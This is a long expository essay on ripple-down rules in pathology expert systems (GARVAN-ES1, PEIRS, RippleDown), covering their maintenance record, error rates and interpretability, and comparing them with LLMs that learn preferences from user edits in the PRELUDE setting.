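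Finally, the guarantee requires that nothing outside the tree change the conclusion. If another program shortens the comments before they reach the doctor, the guarantee covers only the original text. Some extensions of the method itself also break this premise. Richards describes nested ripple-down rules, in which one tree's conclusion can serve as a condition in another. Experts can then define a concept once and reuse it, but changing its definition can change conclusions elsewhere, and the designers acknowledged that local updates could cause inconsistencies. The shared variable `on_t4` caused the same kind of problem in GARVAN-ES1.

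Trees can form a loop in which each uses the other's conclusions. The Logtalk library includes a deliberately faulty example with two sets of rules that keep changing each other's conclusions, and the program stops with an error after three rounds.

### A correct case that nobody stored

The guarantee covers only stored cases, and the program stores a case only when somebody makes a correction. Suppose another patient, Eve, came in after Bill and before Carol. She had a TSH of 60 and a T4 of 3, took no thyroxine and was in hospital with pneumonia. Rule 1 suggested an underactive thyroid. The pathologist agreed, since her TSH was too high to blame on pneumonia. There was nothing to correct, so the program did not store her case.

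The correction for Carol then added rule 3. If Eve's doctor orders another test the following week and the results are the same, her report will now advise repeating the test after recovery, which could delay her treatment. The program checked rule 3 against Ann's case and found no conflict, so it gave no warning. The condition "in hospital and TSH below 20" would have fitted Carol without affecting Eve, but nothing prompted the pathologist to consider a patient like Eve.

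Preston and colleagues acknowledge that the check "is not total validation". In simulations, Kang and colleagues reran every case the system had already processed. The system had either handled each case correctly or been corrected with a new rule, but it now got some of them wrong. The error rate on these cases was always well below the rate on new cases, and the researchers concluded that stored cases provide excellent protection. Their simulated experts sometimes had to pick conditions at random, so human experts might introduce fewer errors. But the results show that a ripple-down rules system can get a case wrong that it once got right, without breaking the guarantee.

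Corrections that are each reasonable can together make a system worse. Finlayson and Compton, in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004), describe a simulated football team controlled by ripple-down rules. By default, the outfield players did nothing in normal play, and the team lost five matches to a benchmark side by two or three goals each. A volunteer then watched replays and added ten rules at moments when a player seemed to be doing the wrong thing. The players now followed the ball and looked much more like footballers, but they lost by between eight and eleven goals. Standing still had been a fairly good defence because it caught the opponents offside. With 91 rules, the team won two matches, drew one and lost two by a single goal. This was one person's rule base, but it shows that success on the cases that prompted the rules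 does not guarantee better results.

The laboratory could close much of the gap by storing every report that a pathologist has accepted. Compton's UNSW slides list comparison with all past cases as an option. The program could then rerun the whole archive after each correction and show the pathologist only the reports whose comments had changed, including Eve's. Somebody would still have to check each one, because a changed comment may correct one that the pathologist accepted in error. The ordinary check has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because if the pathologist was wrong about Ann, it will preserve the mistake.

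### Decision lists and editing a rule in place

The same thyroid rules would also work as a decision list, an ordered list in which the first matching rule gives the answer:

1. If TSH is above 6 and the patient takes thyroxine, the dose looks too low.
2. If TSH is above 6 and the patient is in hospital, repeat the test after recovery.
3. If TSH is above 6, suggest an underactive thyroid.
4. Otherwise, no thyroid disorder.

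This list gives every patient the same comment as the tree and is arguably easier to read, but it is harder to correct. If the pathologist had put "if the patient is in hospital, repeat the test" at the top, the rule would also have applied to inpatients who had a normal TSH or were taking thyroxine. To avoid this, the pathologist must repeat the right conditions in the new rule and put it in the right place, while a ripple-down tree does both automatically. Careful maintainers could get the same protection with a list by doing both by hand.

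They would still lose some information about how the rules are related. Richards cites Scheffer's observation that a decision list does not show whether one rule is a special case of another or merely overlaps with it. The tree shows that rule 2 is a correction to rule 1.

The pathologist could instead edit rule 1 when it fails for Carol, changing its condition to "TSH above 6 and not in hospital". Carol would then fall back to rule 0 and get "no thyroid disorder", so she would need a new rule as well. In the single-conclusion tree, Dev would also lose his comment, because he is in hospital and the program would no longer reach rule 2. His report would read "no thyroid disorder" despite a TSH of 11. Gaines and Compton advise against such edits because the expert has to consider the cases under more than one rule, which leaves more room for mistakes.

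Adding exceptions has a drawback too. To deal with the note "thyroxin ceased last year", the pathologist would add an exception to the rule about low doses for notes containing "ceased", and leave GARVAN-ES1's word list alone. The other rules would go on misreading such notes until each one produced an error and got its own exception.

Compton, Cao and Kerr, in the 2004 workshop proceedings, think that experts lose nothing by giving up the ability to edit rules freely. They see an edit that narrows one rule and adds another as a correction in two steps. They warn that an expert whose first rule was too broad may well make the correction too broad, so every correction needs testing against stored cases. They suggest that all maintenance might consist of adding conclusions and correcting them, but admit they can't prove it.

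Rules that were simply wrong don't fit this view easily. In the purest versions of the method, nobody changes or deletes a rule, but Richards describes how an expert can cancel one by giving it a stopping rule with no condition. The stopping rule blocks the old rule in every case, including the old rule's own cornerstone case, which then needs a new rule to restore its conclusion. This in effect deletes the old rule and temporarily sets the guarantee aside, but the old rule, the stopping rule and the replacement all remain in the record.

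## Results from rule bases in routine use

### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was the first ripple-down rules system in routine clinical use. It added comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, much as GARVAN-ES1 had done for thyroid tests. Richards dates PEIRS to 1989 in one passage and to about 1990 in another, but *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a draft appendix to Compton and Kang's book, gives 1991 to 1995. The appendix is more likely to be right because Compton worked on PEIRS.

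A registrar (a doctor in specialist training) built a rule base of about 2,000 rules. About 200 were written before the system went into use, and the rest came from correcting real reports. In nine months of operation, the team created more than 950 rules. According to Kang and colleagues, the project needed a programmer only at the start, to set up the data.

The cases contained more data than the thyroid examples given earlier. A report could include any of 200 measurements, though it rarely had more than 20. PEIRS also received the patient's last five sets of results, so a condition could refer to the highest value, the average or the net change over time.

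The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. Because the laboratory already paid a pathologist to check every comment, collecting corrections added little cost. The checking also meant that PEIRS never ran unsupervised.

PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case. When a report needed several comments, the pathologist had to add near-duplicate rules, and the developers kept mostly to groups of tests where this seldom happened. The system went out of use when the hospital installed new software that could not send cases to it or receive its comments.

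### Pacific Knowledge Systems

Members of the PEIRS group and some associates then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories under the name RippleDown. The company has traded as Beamtree since 2021. Its software uses the version of the method that allows several conclusions per case. Pathologists build the rules themselves after a few days' training, sometimes starting from a small rule base that the company's staff prepared.

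Richards counted about 100 of the company's rule bases in 14 laboratories in 2009. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives later figures of more than 800 rule bases at over 90 sites, producing a total of over 28 million patient reports a year. It puts the largest rule base at about 16,000 rules. Beamtree's *About RippleDown* mentions many rule bases with tens of thousands of rules, which may reflect later growth, but it is a sales page and gives no exact sizes.

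The company reports that adding a rule takes a median of a minute or two. The appendix also describes one rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. That makes at most 98 hours in all, or just under two minutes per rule. At a large private practice with laboratories across Australia and in Asia, pathologists spent 353 hours adding 16,558 rules to seven rule bases, an average of 77 seconds each, while those rule bases interpreted 6.3 million cases.

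Adding rules to RippleDown looks far faster than maintaining GARVAN-ES1, whose maintainers managed about two rules a day, but part of the difference comes from what each figure covers. The GARVAN-ES1 figure includes time spent on failed repairs. A pathologist using RippleDown has already noticed the mistake and seen which features of the case matter, as the appendix points out, and only has to select them on the screen. Even so, the long search for a repair that breaks no stored case has largely disappeared.

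In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), Compton and three colleagues used the company's logs to follow rule bases over several years. Experts kept adding rules throughout and could add them very quickly regardless of the rule base's size or age. The researchers assume that the experts saw a need for the changes and that the ease of making them helped. They leave open whether experts in other fields would do the same.

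Adding a rule to a base of several thousand can take a minute only because the pathologist doesn't have to read the others. This is a great practical strength, but it also lets a rule base grow for eight years without anybody reading it through. The time per rule therefore measures how easy the system is to correct. An auditor would want to know how long a newcomer takes to find the reason for a rule, or to predict how the system will treat a new kind of patient. Such predictions are likely to get harder as exceptions accumulate. The logs don't include times for either task.

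Nearly all these figures come from the company or from people close to it, and Compton has a small shareholding, according to the appendix. Rule counts and hours from automatic logs are less prone to wishful thinking than opinions are, but the company still chose what to log and release. The customers' behaviour is more persuasive, because Richards notes that the rule bases kept growing after the company began charging for each use. The laboratories evidently found the comments worth paying for.

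### How often the rules needed correcting

The most detailed figures on corrections are in a company white paper, *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013), which analysed monthly logs from 185 rule bases in 12 laboratories in 2011. "Auto-validation" means sending a report to the doctor without a person checking it first.

| Group | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 7.5 million | |
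| Reports that went out unchecked | 6.4 million | 85.4% of all reports |
| Reports that a person checked | 1.1 million | 14.6% of all reports |
| Reports that the checker changed | 106,000 | 9.7% of checked reports |
| Changed reports that led to a new rule | 3,700 | 3.5% of changed reports |

The last two counts follow from Compton's percentages. One passage gives 7.5 million as the number of unchecked reports, but the percentages fit only if that is the total number of reports. The paper also gives the period as April to May in one place and April to September in others.

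Staff sometimes changed reports that were not wrong. Some comments were internal notes, such as a request to check a suspect result, which staff had to remove before the report went out. Some checkers adjusted the wording, and Compton reports anecdotes about senior trainees who liked to reword comments in their own style. A checker could refer a changed report to the expert in charge of the rules, who might decide the original wording was better.

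Compton therefore prefers to measure errors by the rate of new rules, which was 0.3% of checked reports. That figure is probably too low, because it would miss any real mistake that a checker corrected but didn't refer. The 9.7% is too high for the reasons Compton gives, so the proportion of checked reports with a mistake that somebody noticed probably lies between the two.

The rate of new rules also depends partly on how willing each laboratory's staff are to write them. One laboratory used RippleDown to write detailed letters about bone density and checked every letter. Its staff changed 2.5% of the letters, and 53% of those changes led to a new rule. About 1.3% of all its letters therefore led to a new rule, roughly four times the overall rate. Compton attributes this to continued efforts to improve the letters in a highly complex field.

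The experts made a rule from about one in 28 changed reports. Software that learned from every change would also have learned from the trainees' preferred wording and the removal of internal notes.

The 6.4 million unchecked reports are harder to assess. A laboratory allows automatic release for a type of report after seeing how often pathologists have accepted it unchanged. If it sets the level at 95%, the software releases 95% of those reports directly and randomly selects the other 5% for a person to check. That random sample could give a fair estimate of the errors in the unchecked reports of the same type. The published 9.7% can't serve as that estimate because it also includes types of report that the laboratories always check.

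A better test is to have experts review reports that the software would have released. Compton describes two such studies of Valab, an older program that decides whether results can go out unchecked. In one, the experts thought about 14% of 591 blood-cell reports needed a person's attention, and Valab would have released 29% of those. In the other, which used 200 reports with abnormal results, the figure was 25%. Individual experts would have released between 75% and 95% of the reports, so their judgment is an imperfect standard too. RippleDown's monthly logs count reports, changes and rules, so mistakes that nobody looked for would not appear in them.

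Compton describes a rule base whose checkers at first changed about 7% of reports. The rate fell almost to zero after the expert added seven rules. When the laboratory began releasing about half the reports automatically, the rate rose again among the reports still being checked, and the expert added another 43 rules. Automatic release then rose to about 80%. Afterwards the rate of changes fell to zero without any new rules. Compton suggests that the staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making, but they might equally have stopped reading closely because the program was nearly always right.

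Software can also flag cases unlike any a rule has handled before. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tested a warning that appears when any value in a case falls outside the range for earlier cases that satisfied the same sequence of rules. In trials with a simulated expert, the warnings identified many but not all of the errors.

Such a warning would have helped Eve, the inpatient with a TSH of 60 whom the rule for Carol wrongly covered. If Carol's TSH of 9 was the only value that rule had handled, Eve's would have triggered the warning. But nearly any other patient's would have too, because one case gives a very narrow range, so the warnings become useful only after a rule has handled many cases. Richards adds that one version needed extra knowledge to prevent pointless checks, such as looking for an ovulation result in a male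 patient.

### Programs in place of experts

A fair comparison of methods for collecting expert knowledge would need several pathologists to build the same rule base from scratch, and their time is expensive. In *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation*, Cao and Compton say this cost is why such methods are so hard to compare. In the 1990s, researchers on ripple-down rules used programs as simulated experts instead, and others now do the same to test LLMs that learn from edits.

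Kang and colleagues used three sets of cases: thyroid reports, chess positions and noughts and crosses. For each set, a machine-learning program called Induct used all the cases to build a rule base that guided the simulated expert. The researchers then gave the cases one at a time to a ripple-down rules system that started empty. When the system's conclusion was wrong, the simulated expert ran the case through Induct's rule base and noted which conditions had led to the answer there. The expert used those conditions to choose among the features that distinguished the new case from the stored ones.

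The researchers varied the expert's skill by changing how much of Induct's reasoning it could use. The most skilled version used every condition. Of two intermediate versions, one used only the top condition in the list and the other only the bottom one. The unskilled version picked a distinguishing feature at random. The researchers repeated the procedure with the cases in nine random orders, always keeping the last quarter of the cases for testing.

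Before any corrections, the default conclusion was wrong for 37.4% of the noughts and crosses positions. Errors fell as corrections accumulated and were still falling when the cases ran out. All the simulated experts except the random one ended with error rates comparable to Induct's alone, though Induct was marginally better after many cases. On the chess positions, the corrected rule bases had fewer errors than Induct at first, and Induct caught up only after about 40% of the cases.

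More skill, as the researchers defined it, did not always help. A rule that includes every available condition may be so specific that it misses similar cases, which then need their own rules. With single-conclusion trees on the thyroid data, one intermediate expert outperformed the most skilled one because it chose conditions from the bottom of the feature list. The first 19 of the 32 features came mostly from doctors' notes and the source of the request and were usually false, so an expert that avoided them tended to pick more relevant conditions.

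Results varied less across the nine case orders when the system allowed several conclusions than they did with single-conclusion trees, even though each case in these data sets needed only one conclusion. The researchers suggest that comparing a new rule with many stored cases makes it more robust, and that knowledge is less likely to be hidden in one branch where other cases can't reach it. They expected this to reduce corrections as well, but the reduction was clear only for experts of intermediate skill.

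Induct's rule bases were always smaller than the corrected ones. In earlier simulations, ripple-down rule bases were about the same size as those of C4.5, a standard machine-learning program, while Induct's were about half as large. So an auditor reading a history of corrections may have roughly twice as much to read as with the most compact set of rules for the same job, but each rule has a case behind it.

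A serious weakness of the simulations is that Induct built the simulated experts' knowledge from all the cases, including the quarter kept for testing. The experts' choices therefore drew on answers they should not have had, which would make the results look too good. However, Kang and colleagues expected real experts to do better, because the simulated ones often had to choose conditions at random. They ran no statistical tests and discussed the differences only qualitatively.

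A simulated expert's standard for the right answer also never changes. Cao and Compton tried to make the simulations more realistic by analysing the kinds of error that human experts make when they build a rule base. But even a simulation with realistic mistakes measures only whether the finished system gets cases right, not whether a person would understand its rules.

### Indian street addresses at IBM

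*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes work from 2010 in which IBM researchers tested ripple-down rules as a way to clean up Indian street addresses by identifying the parts of each one. They compared the rules with a commercial tool, a decision tree and a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each word partly based on the words around it.

All the methods performed similarly on new addresses from the same part of India as the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. The appendix gives no error rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It attributes the difference to the rule writers' understanding of what an address should look like, whereas the other methods had learned statistical patterns from one area. That is plausible, and it would be an important advantage for expert corrections, but the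 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from that of the rules' structure, so experts might have done just as well with an ordinary list of rules.

IBM also changed the method. Each part of an address had its own tree, and some of the first rules did not come from cases. The rules matched words against dictionaries, so people could fix some mistakes by updating a dictionary instead of adding a rule. Such updates carry the same risk as edits to GARVAN-ES1's word lists. If IBM's advantage came partly from the dictionaries, that advantage is not evidence for the guarantee.

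IBM named the project a "Research Accomplishment", an award for research that brings in at least $10 million of new business. The project was not independent of the method's founders, though, because Ashwin Srinivasan, who had programmed the original PEIRS, introduced ripple-down rules to IBM.

Most of the other known industrial uses have similar links. An engineer from Pacific Knowledge Systems took the method to Ivis, whose software recommended products to online shoppers and reportedly had hundreds of thousands of rules by 2006. A former Ivis engineer then founded Erudine, which used the method to reproduce the behaviour of old software. The appendix lists only one industrial use without such a link, an open-source workflow program called YAWL. Good results from people who learned the method first-hand are weaker evidence that people without such links could learn it and do as well.

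## Whether people can understand a large set of exceptions

Suppose two people want to understand a laboratory's ripple-down rules. A doctor wants to know why one patient's report advises repeating the test. The laboratory's new head wants to know what comments the rules produce for pregnant women with a high TSH before letting those reports go out unchecked.

The doctor needs only the path that one case took, but the head of the laboratory needs every rule that could apply to pregnant women. A search for "pregnant" would miss some of those rules, because a rule about high TSH with no condition on pregnancy also covers pregnant women.

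### Explaining one report

Ripple-down rules let the doctor see why a report got its comment. For Carol's report, the path through the rules shows that she has a high TSH, takes no thyroxine and is in hospital. Comparing her with Ann, who was not in hospital, also shows why the two got different comments.

Richards (2003), in *Knowledge-Based System Explanation*, argues that a program need not tailor a line of reasoning to each user. It may be just as useful to give people the relevant cases, the history of exceptions and some browsing tools, and let them work out the reasoning themselves. This would have helped with Eve, the inpatient with a TSH of 60 who wrongly got Carol's comment. Eve meets all three conditions on her path, so the path alone doesn't reveal the error. But a doctor who saw that the pathologist had written the rule for a patient with a TSH of 9 would have good reason to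 doubt the comment.

The explanations are often short. The average PEIRS rule had only one or two conditions, according to Compton and colleagues, and Richards reports that corrections usually go two or three rules deep in systems that allow several conclusions. Explanations from single-conclusion trees can be longer because most of the rules end up on if-not branches. A full explanation may then list many conditions that were false, such as "not pregnant, not on lithium, not a newborn". The program could hide these, but the remaining conditions would not be enough to determine the comment.

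### Obstacles to an overall view

Corrections made years apart can put the same knowledge in different places. Suryanto and Compton, in *Learning classification taxonomies from a classification knowledge based system*, studied five pathology rule bases with 25 to 320 rules each. They print two rules for the same comment, which notes that a patient's blood fats are satisfactory but that LDL, a form of cholesterol, was once raised. One rule requires a current LDL of 3.4 or less and an earlier value above 3.4. The other requires a current value in the "normal" range and an earlier one in the "high" range. The rules probably mean much the same, but a reader has to look up both ranges to be sure.

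Experts can also type a new comment instead of choosing one from the list, so the same conclusion may appear in several wordings. Anyone who collects the rules for only one wording will then miss the rules that word the conclusion differently.

Exact repetition seems to be less of a problem. Suryanto, Richards and Compton (1999), in *The automatic compression of multiple classification ripple down rule knowledge based systems*, tried to remove repeated knowledge from a pathology rule base and found little to remove. However, a program can merge only what it detects as the same, so it may well have missed comments that repeated each other in different words.

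The compression results also suggest that experts tend to start with rules that are too general and narrow them later with exceptions. The rules nearest the top, which a reader meets first, may therefore be the poorest guide to what the system does. Suryanto and Compton measure this with a ratio:

quality of a rule = cases the rule decides / cases decided by the rule and all the exceptions below it

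In their toy example, a rule recommends swimming on sunny days. Of ten sunny cases, exceptions assign two to an indoor pool, three to the beach and three to chess. The original rule decides the other two, so its quality is 0.2. Someone who read only that rule would correctly predict the system's recommendation in only two of the ten cases.

Deleting obsolete rules would help readers and can also help the system. Richards describes experiments in which deleting and pruning rules worked very well when the mix of cases changed over time. The laboratory could keep the history by archiving the old version. But each deletion can send cases to a different rule, so somebody would have to recheck the stored cases.

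Some rule conditions exist only because they distinguished two patients. Suryanto and Compton found pairs of comments that seemed to give the same clinical advice but could never occur together, because one was for men and the other for women. They could not tell whether the distinction mattered medically, and a reader of the rules would have the same trouble. The pathologist may have thought sex was important or just picked the most convenient difference.

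A reviewer can catch some bad conditions by checking their direction. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites evidence that experts find rules more acceptable when the conditions point the way they expect. "TSH below 13" would look odd in a rule that reports too low a dose of thyroxine, because a high TSH suggests too low a dose. A condition on sex has no expected direction, so this check would not help with it.

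Exceptions also change the scope of the rules above them, but a reader doesn't need to study the whole branch to work out when a rule applies. Gaines, in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, points out that whether a rule supplies the conclusion depends only on the path to it and its immediate exceptions. In the thyroid tree, rule 1 supplies the conclusion for a high-TSH case unless the patient takes thyroxine or is in hospital, however many exceptions the laboratory later adds to rules 2 and 3.

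That shows when rule 1 decides a case, but a deeper exception can give the same comment. To correct Eve's report, the pathologist might add an exception to rule 3 that suggests an underactive thyroid for inpatients with a TSH above 20. To find every patient who gets that comment, a reader has to check the deeper exceptions as well.

Rewriting the rules without exceptions would usually make them much harder to understand. Suryanto and Compton found one rule with ten exceptions of five conditions each, which a person can read in a few minutes. The rule decides a case only if every exception fails, and an exception fails if any one of its five conditions is false. Replacing the rule with plain lists of conditions would therefore take 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, separate rules.

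### Overviews derived from the rules

*Knowledge acquisition first, modelling later* acknowledges that ripple-down rules provide no model of the expert's terms and how they relate to one another. Researchers have tried to derive one from the finished rules with formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that groups things by the features they share. Richards, in *Ripple Down Rules with Formal Concept Analysis*, demonstrates it on a small rule base for prescribing contact lenses:

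| Rule | Conditions on its path | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always true | None |
| 2 | Normal tears, no astigmatism | Soft |
| 3 | Normal tears, no astigmatism, age-related loss of near focus, short-sighted | None |
| 4 | Normal tears, astigmatism, short-sighted | Hard |
| 5 | Normal tears, astigmatism, young | Hard |

A formal concept pairs a set of rules with a set of conditions. The conditions are all the ones that the rules share, and the rules are all the ones whose paths contain every one of those conditions. The program finds these pairs by working out which conditions the rules share.

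The five rules yield nine concepts. Five simply correspond to the individual rules, and one contains every condition but no rule. The other three are new groupings:

- Normal tears (rules 2 to 5)
- Normal tears and astigmatism (rules 4 and 5)
- Normal tears and short sight (rules 3 and 4)

Grouping the rules by astigmatism is useful because it shows what the two hard-lens rules have in common, which no single rule states. Grouping them by short sight is probably not useful, because it puts a rule for hard lenses with a rule for no lenses.

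This works well with five rules, but in the worst case each extra rule can double the number of concepts. Suryanto and Compton report that the full diagram for a rule base was so complex that sections of it were more useful. Users chose these sections themselves or found them with a program that looks for similar rules. Richards and Malik, in *Multi-level knowledge discovery from rule bases*, applied the method to chemical pathology so that people could ask questions at several levels of detail. The method therefore suits somebody who already has a question, such as the head of the laboratory with a concern about pregnancy, but is much less help in finding problems nobody has thought of.

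Suryanto and Compton tried to get a simpler overview by relating whole comments to one another. Their program gathers all the rules for each comment. It then scores each pair of comments from 0 to 1 on how similar they are, whether one covers the other, and whether they exclude each other. The score for whether rule X covers rule Y is

score = (b / n) × Q(X) × Q(Y)

where n is the number of different features that the two paths mention, b is the number on which X's condition is the same as Y's or broader, and Q is the quality ratio defined above. A feature that X doesn't mention counts as broader. The program combines the scores of individual rules into a score for the two comments.

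In one rule base, the comment that thyroid levels are normal covered the comment that they are consistent with adequate hormone replacement, with a score of 0.866. This makes medical sense because an adequate dose brings the levels roughly to normal. But few relations were exact. In a rule base about iron, only 16 covering relations and eight exclusions scored 1, and no two comments were fully alike.

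The resulting overview is therefore largely a set of approximations. An inspector who took 0.866 to mean "always" would sometimes predict the wrong comment. Suryanto and Compton describe the measures as heuristics, and medical experts had not yet examined the results in detail. The overview does not affect the reports, so the laboratory has to regenerate it after each correction to keep it accurate.

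Nested ripple-down rules avoid that gap by making the concepts part of the working rules. The head of the laboratory then has fewer conditions to read, and the definitions actually determine the reports. But changing one definition can alter conclusions elsewhere, as described earlier, and nesting also makes the doctor's task harder. Richards notes that following related concepts, which may take several rounds of reasoning, is quite different from reading one path in order, and that software has to help users keep track.

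### Credentials and prudence

Other remedies help the reader judge how far to trust a rule, even without understanding it. Compton and colleagues use the term "credentials" for a simple record of how many cases have satisfied a rule, how many corrections it has needed and how often it has needed them. A rule that has handled thousands of reports without correction deserves more trust than one that has handled three. An inspector short of time could start with the rules that have needed the most corrections. The researchers collected these figures and expected users to find them helpful, but did not test this.

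"Prudence" is their name for the warnings about unfamiliar cases described earlier. The researchers compared errors that drew no warning with warnings that turned out to be needless:

| Cases and expert | Errors with no warning | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, human expert | None | About 40% |
| Thyroid, simulated expert | 8% to 14% | About 15% |
| Chess, simulated expert | 19% | 7% |
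| Noughts and crosses, simulated expert | 28% | 14% |

The result with the human expert comes from an earlier study, in which the researchers rebuilt 600 rules by hand. Catching every error required someone to check a great many correct reports. The lower thyroid figure for the simulated expert comes from correcting every error, and the higher one from correcting only the errors that triggered a warning.

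Nearly all the missed thyroid errors the researchers examined involved patients with almost normal results. Several slightly abnormal values together required a different comment, but each value was within the familiar range.

The human expert thought most of the needless warnings were easy to dismiss. A record high TSH, for example, is no reason to doubt that a patient has an underactive thyroid. The researchers proposed suppressing such warnings with a second set of ripple-down rules, but did not test this. An inspector would then have to understand the second set too.

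In one variant of the experiment, the program compared a new thyroid case with all earlier cases that had received the same conclusion, rather than with earlier cases on the same path. The share of errors it missed rose from 8% to 52%. Different rules can reach the same conclusion for very different patients, and pooling those patients made unusual cases look ordinary. A summary organised by comment, if used in place of the rules, could easily hide the same differences.

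### Studies of people reading rules

Gaines quotes the AI researcher Donald Michie on a computer-generated decision tree for a chess ending. The tree was entirely correct, but to human chess experts it was "just a total blackout". Gaines's answer was to merge repeated parts and use exceptions. He scored the results with a formula:

complexity = (N + 2E + 2C) / 5

N is the number of boxes in the diagram, E the number of extra connecting lines, and C the number of conditions and conclusions. For another chess ending, with 647 positions, an ordinary decision tree scored 33.2 and a version with exceptions scored 6.2. Both classified every position correctly.

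The simpler diagram looks far easier to follow. But Gaines designed the formula to match his own sense of which diagrams were simpler, and he wrote that psychological experiments were still necessary. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* repeats a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. It also distinguishes understanding a model well enough to apply it by hand from finding it convincing. A pathologist could find every rule convincing and still be unable to work out the comment for the next patient.

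*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly hard to interpret, and reviews several experiments with readers. In one, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, in which a rule applies only if the earlier ones failed. The if-not branches of a single-conclusion tree work like "else", so this result favours the form that allows several conclusions. But that form also has exceptions, so a reader still has to remember which rule overrides which.

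The best layout also seems to depend on the task. In one experiment, people applied investment rules better with trees than with tables. In another, structured text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find particular conditions. So the doctor and the head of the laboratory might reasonably want different displays of the same rules.

None of these experiments used ripple-down rules, and no published study appears to have asked people to predict how a large ripple-down rule base would treat new cases. Richards evaluated her explanation tools in 2003, but her explanations mainly help a user decide whether to accept a recommendation the system has already made. Her later review mentions an interactive version in which users supply missing facts and the program processes the case again. Unpublished simulations of this version gave poor results. The suspected reason was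 that users would find it very hard to anticipate how even a small change might move a case to another path. This is a plausible guess based on simulations.

A laboratory could run the missing test on a sample of its archived cases, using the measure described earlier. It would ask pathologists who hadn't written the rules to predict the program's comments with and without the rule base. The pathologists would probably predict most comments correctly without it, because the rules mostly agree with ordinary medical practice. The sample would therefore need plenty of cases like Eve's, in which the program's comment differs from the one a good doctor would expect.

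## What a user's edit shows and what it leaves out

The pathologist who corrected Carol's report gave the program a new comment, a condition that justified it ("in hospital") and a comparison with Ann's stored case. Someone who edits an LLM's draft gives only the equivalent of the new comment.

| | Correction in ripple-down rules | Edit to an LLM's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Right output for this case | The expert states it | The user writes it out |
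| What was wrong | The expert rejects a particular conclusion | Software must work it out by comparing two texts |
| Reason | A condition that is true of the case | None |
| Where it applies next | Only to cases that the faulty rule decided | Not stated |
| Check against earlier cases | Before the rule takes effect | None |
| Extra effort | Usually a minute or two | None |

The expert's condition may be a poor one, as "TSH below 13" was, but a colleague can at least find it and dispute it.

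In laboratories using RippleDown, an expert decided whether a change to one report should apply to others and, if so, wrote down the conditions. Only about one changed report in 28 led to a new rule. Software that learns directly from edits has to do both steps without the expert.

### An email to a supplier

Suppose an LLM drafts this reply to Marta, who sells cardboard boxes and wrote ten minutes ago:

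> Hi Marta, I hope you're well. Thank you for sending the quote so quickly. Could you confirm that the 500 boxes will arrive by 12 May? Please let me know if you need anything else from us.

The user cuts everything except the question about the boxes and sends it. At least five rules fit this edit, and they lead to different drafts of the next email:

| Leave out the greeting and pleasantries... | First email to a new supplier, with several questions | Reply to a customer with several complaints | New email asking a colleague one quick question |
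|---|---|---|---|
| in every email | No greeting | No greeting | No greeting |
| to suppliers | No greeting | Greeting | Greeting |
| in replies | Greeting | No greeting | Greeting |
| when asking a single question | Greeting | Greeting | No greeting |
| just this once, because the user was in a hurry | Greeting | Greeting | Greeting |

All five produce the same email to Marta, so the edit can't show which is right. If the system guesses wrong, it could send a curt reply to an angry customer.

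A stored case would help here. Suppose the user had earlier read and approved a full greeting in a first email to another supplier. That email would rule out the rules "in every email" and "to suppliers", because either would have removed its greeting. If the program showed the two emails side by side, the user could pick the difference that mattered, such as that Marta's email was a reply.

A program has to guess the user's reasons before it can count the edits. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that a single intent accounts for. If the user only wanted a shorter email, all the deletions are one edit. If they cut the greeting because the conversation was already under way and the last sentence because it sounded insincere, there are at least two.

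### The PRELUDE setting

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, give the problem a formal setting called PRELUDE. A user works with an LLM system over T rounds, and each round t goes as follows:

1. The user presents a context xₜ, such as a request and some notes.
2. The system infers a preference fₜ from the context and earlier rounds, and uses it to write a response yₜ.
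3. The user edits the response into yₜ′. If they change nothing, yₜ′ = yₜ.
4. The system incurs an edit cost cₜ = Δ(yₜ, yₜ′).

The aim is to minimize the total cost, c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_T. Δ is the edit distance, which Gao and colleagues count in tokens, the pieces of text that an LLM processes. If we count whole words instead, the edit to Marta's email has a cost of 25, because the user deleted 25 of 37 words. Changing "500" to "5,000" would have a cost of only 1, although getting the number of boxes wrong by a factor of ten is much worse than including an unwanted greeting. The cost roughly measures the user's effort, but not how much the change mattered.

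PRELUDE assumes that an unstated user preference, fₜ*, drives every edit in the round, and that the user would make the fewest edits if the system inferred it correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some edits might remain even then, because the LLM may apply the preference badly or the user may edit inconsistently. They also accept that preferences can change over time or depend on information missing from the context.

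The assumption is almost impossible to refute because the preference can differ from one context to the next. If the user changes "12 May" to "19 May", one can always say that they preferred 19 May in this context, but that doesn't help predict any other edit. A preference is worth learning only if it recurs in contexts that software can recognise as similar. Real edits are less orderly than those in PRELUDE's main experiments, where preferences recurred because GPT-4 played the user and edited to satisfy a fixed preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles.

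### Edits that correct facts

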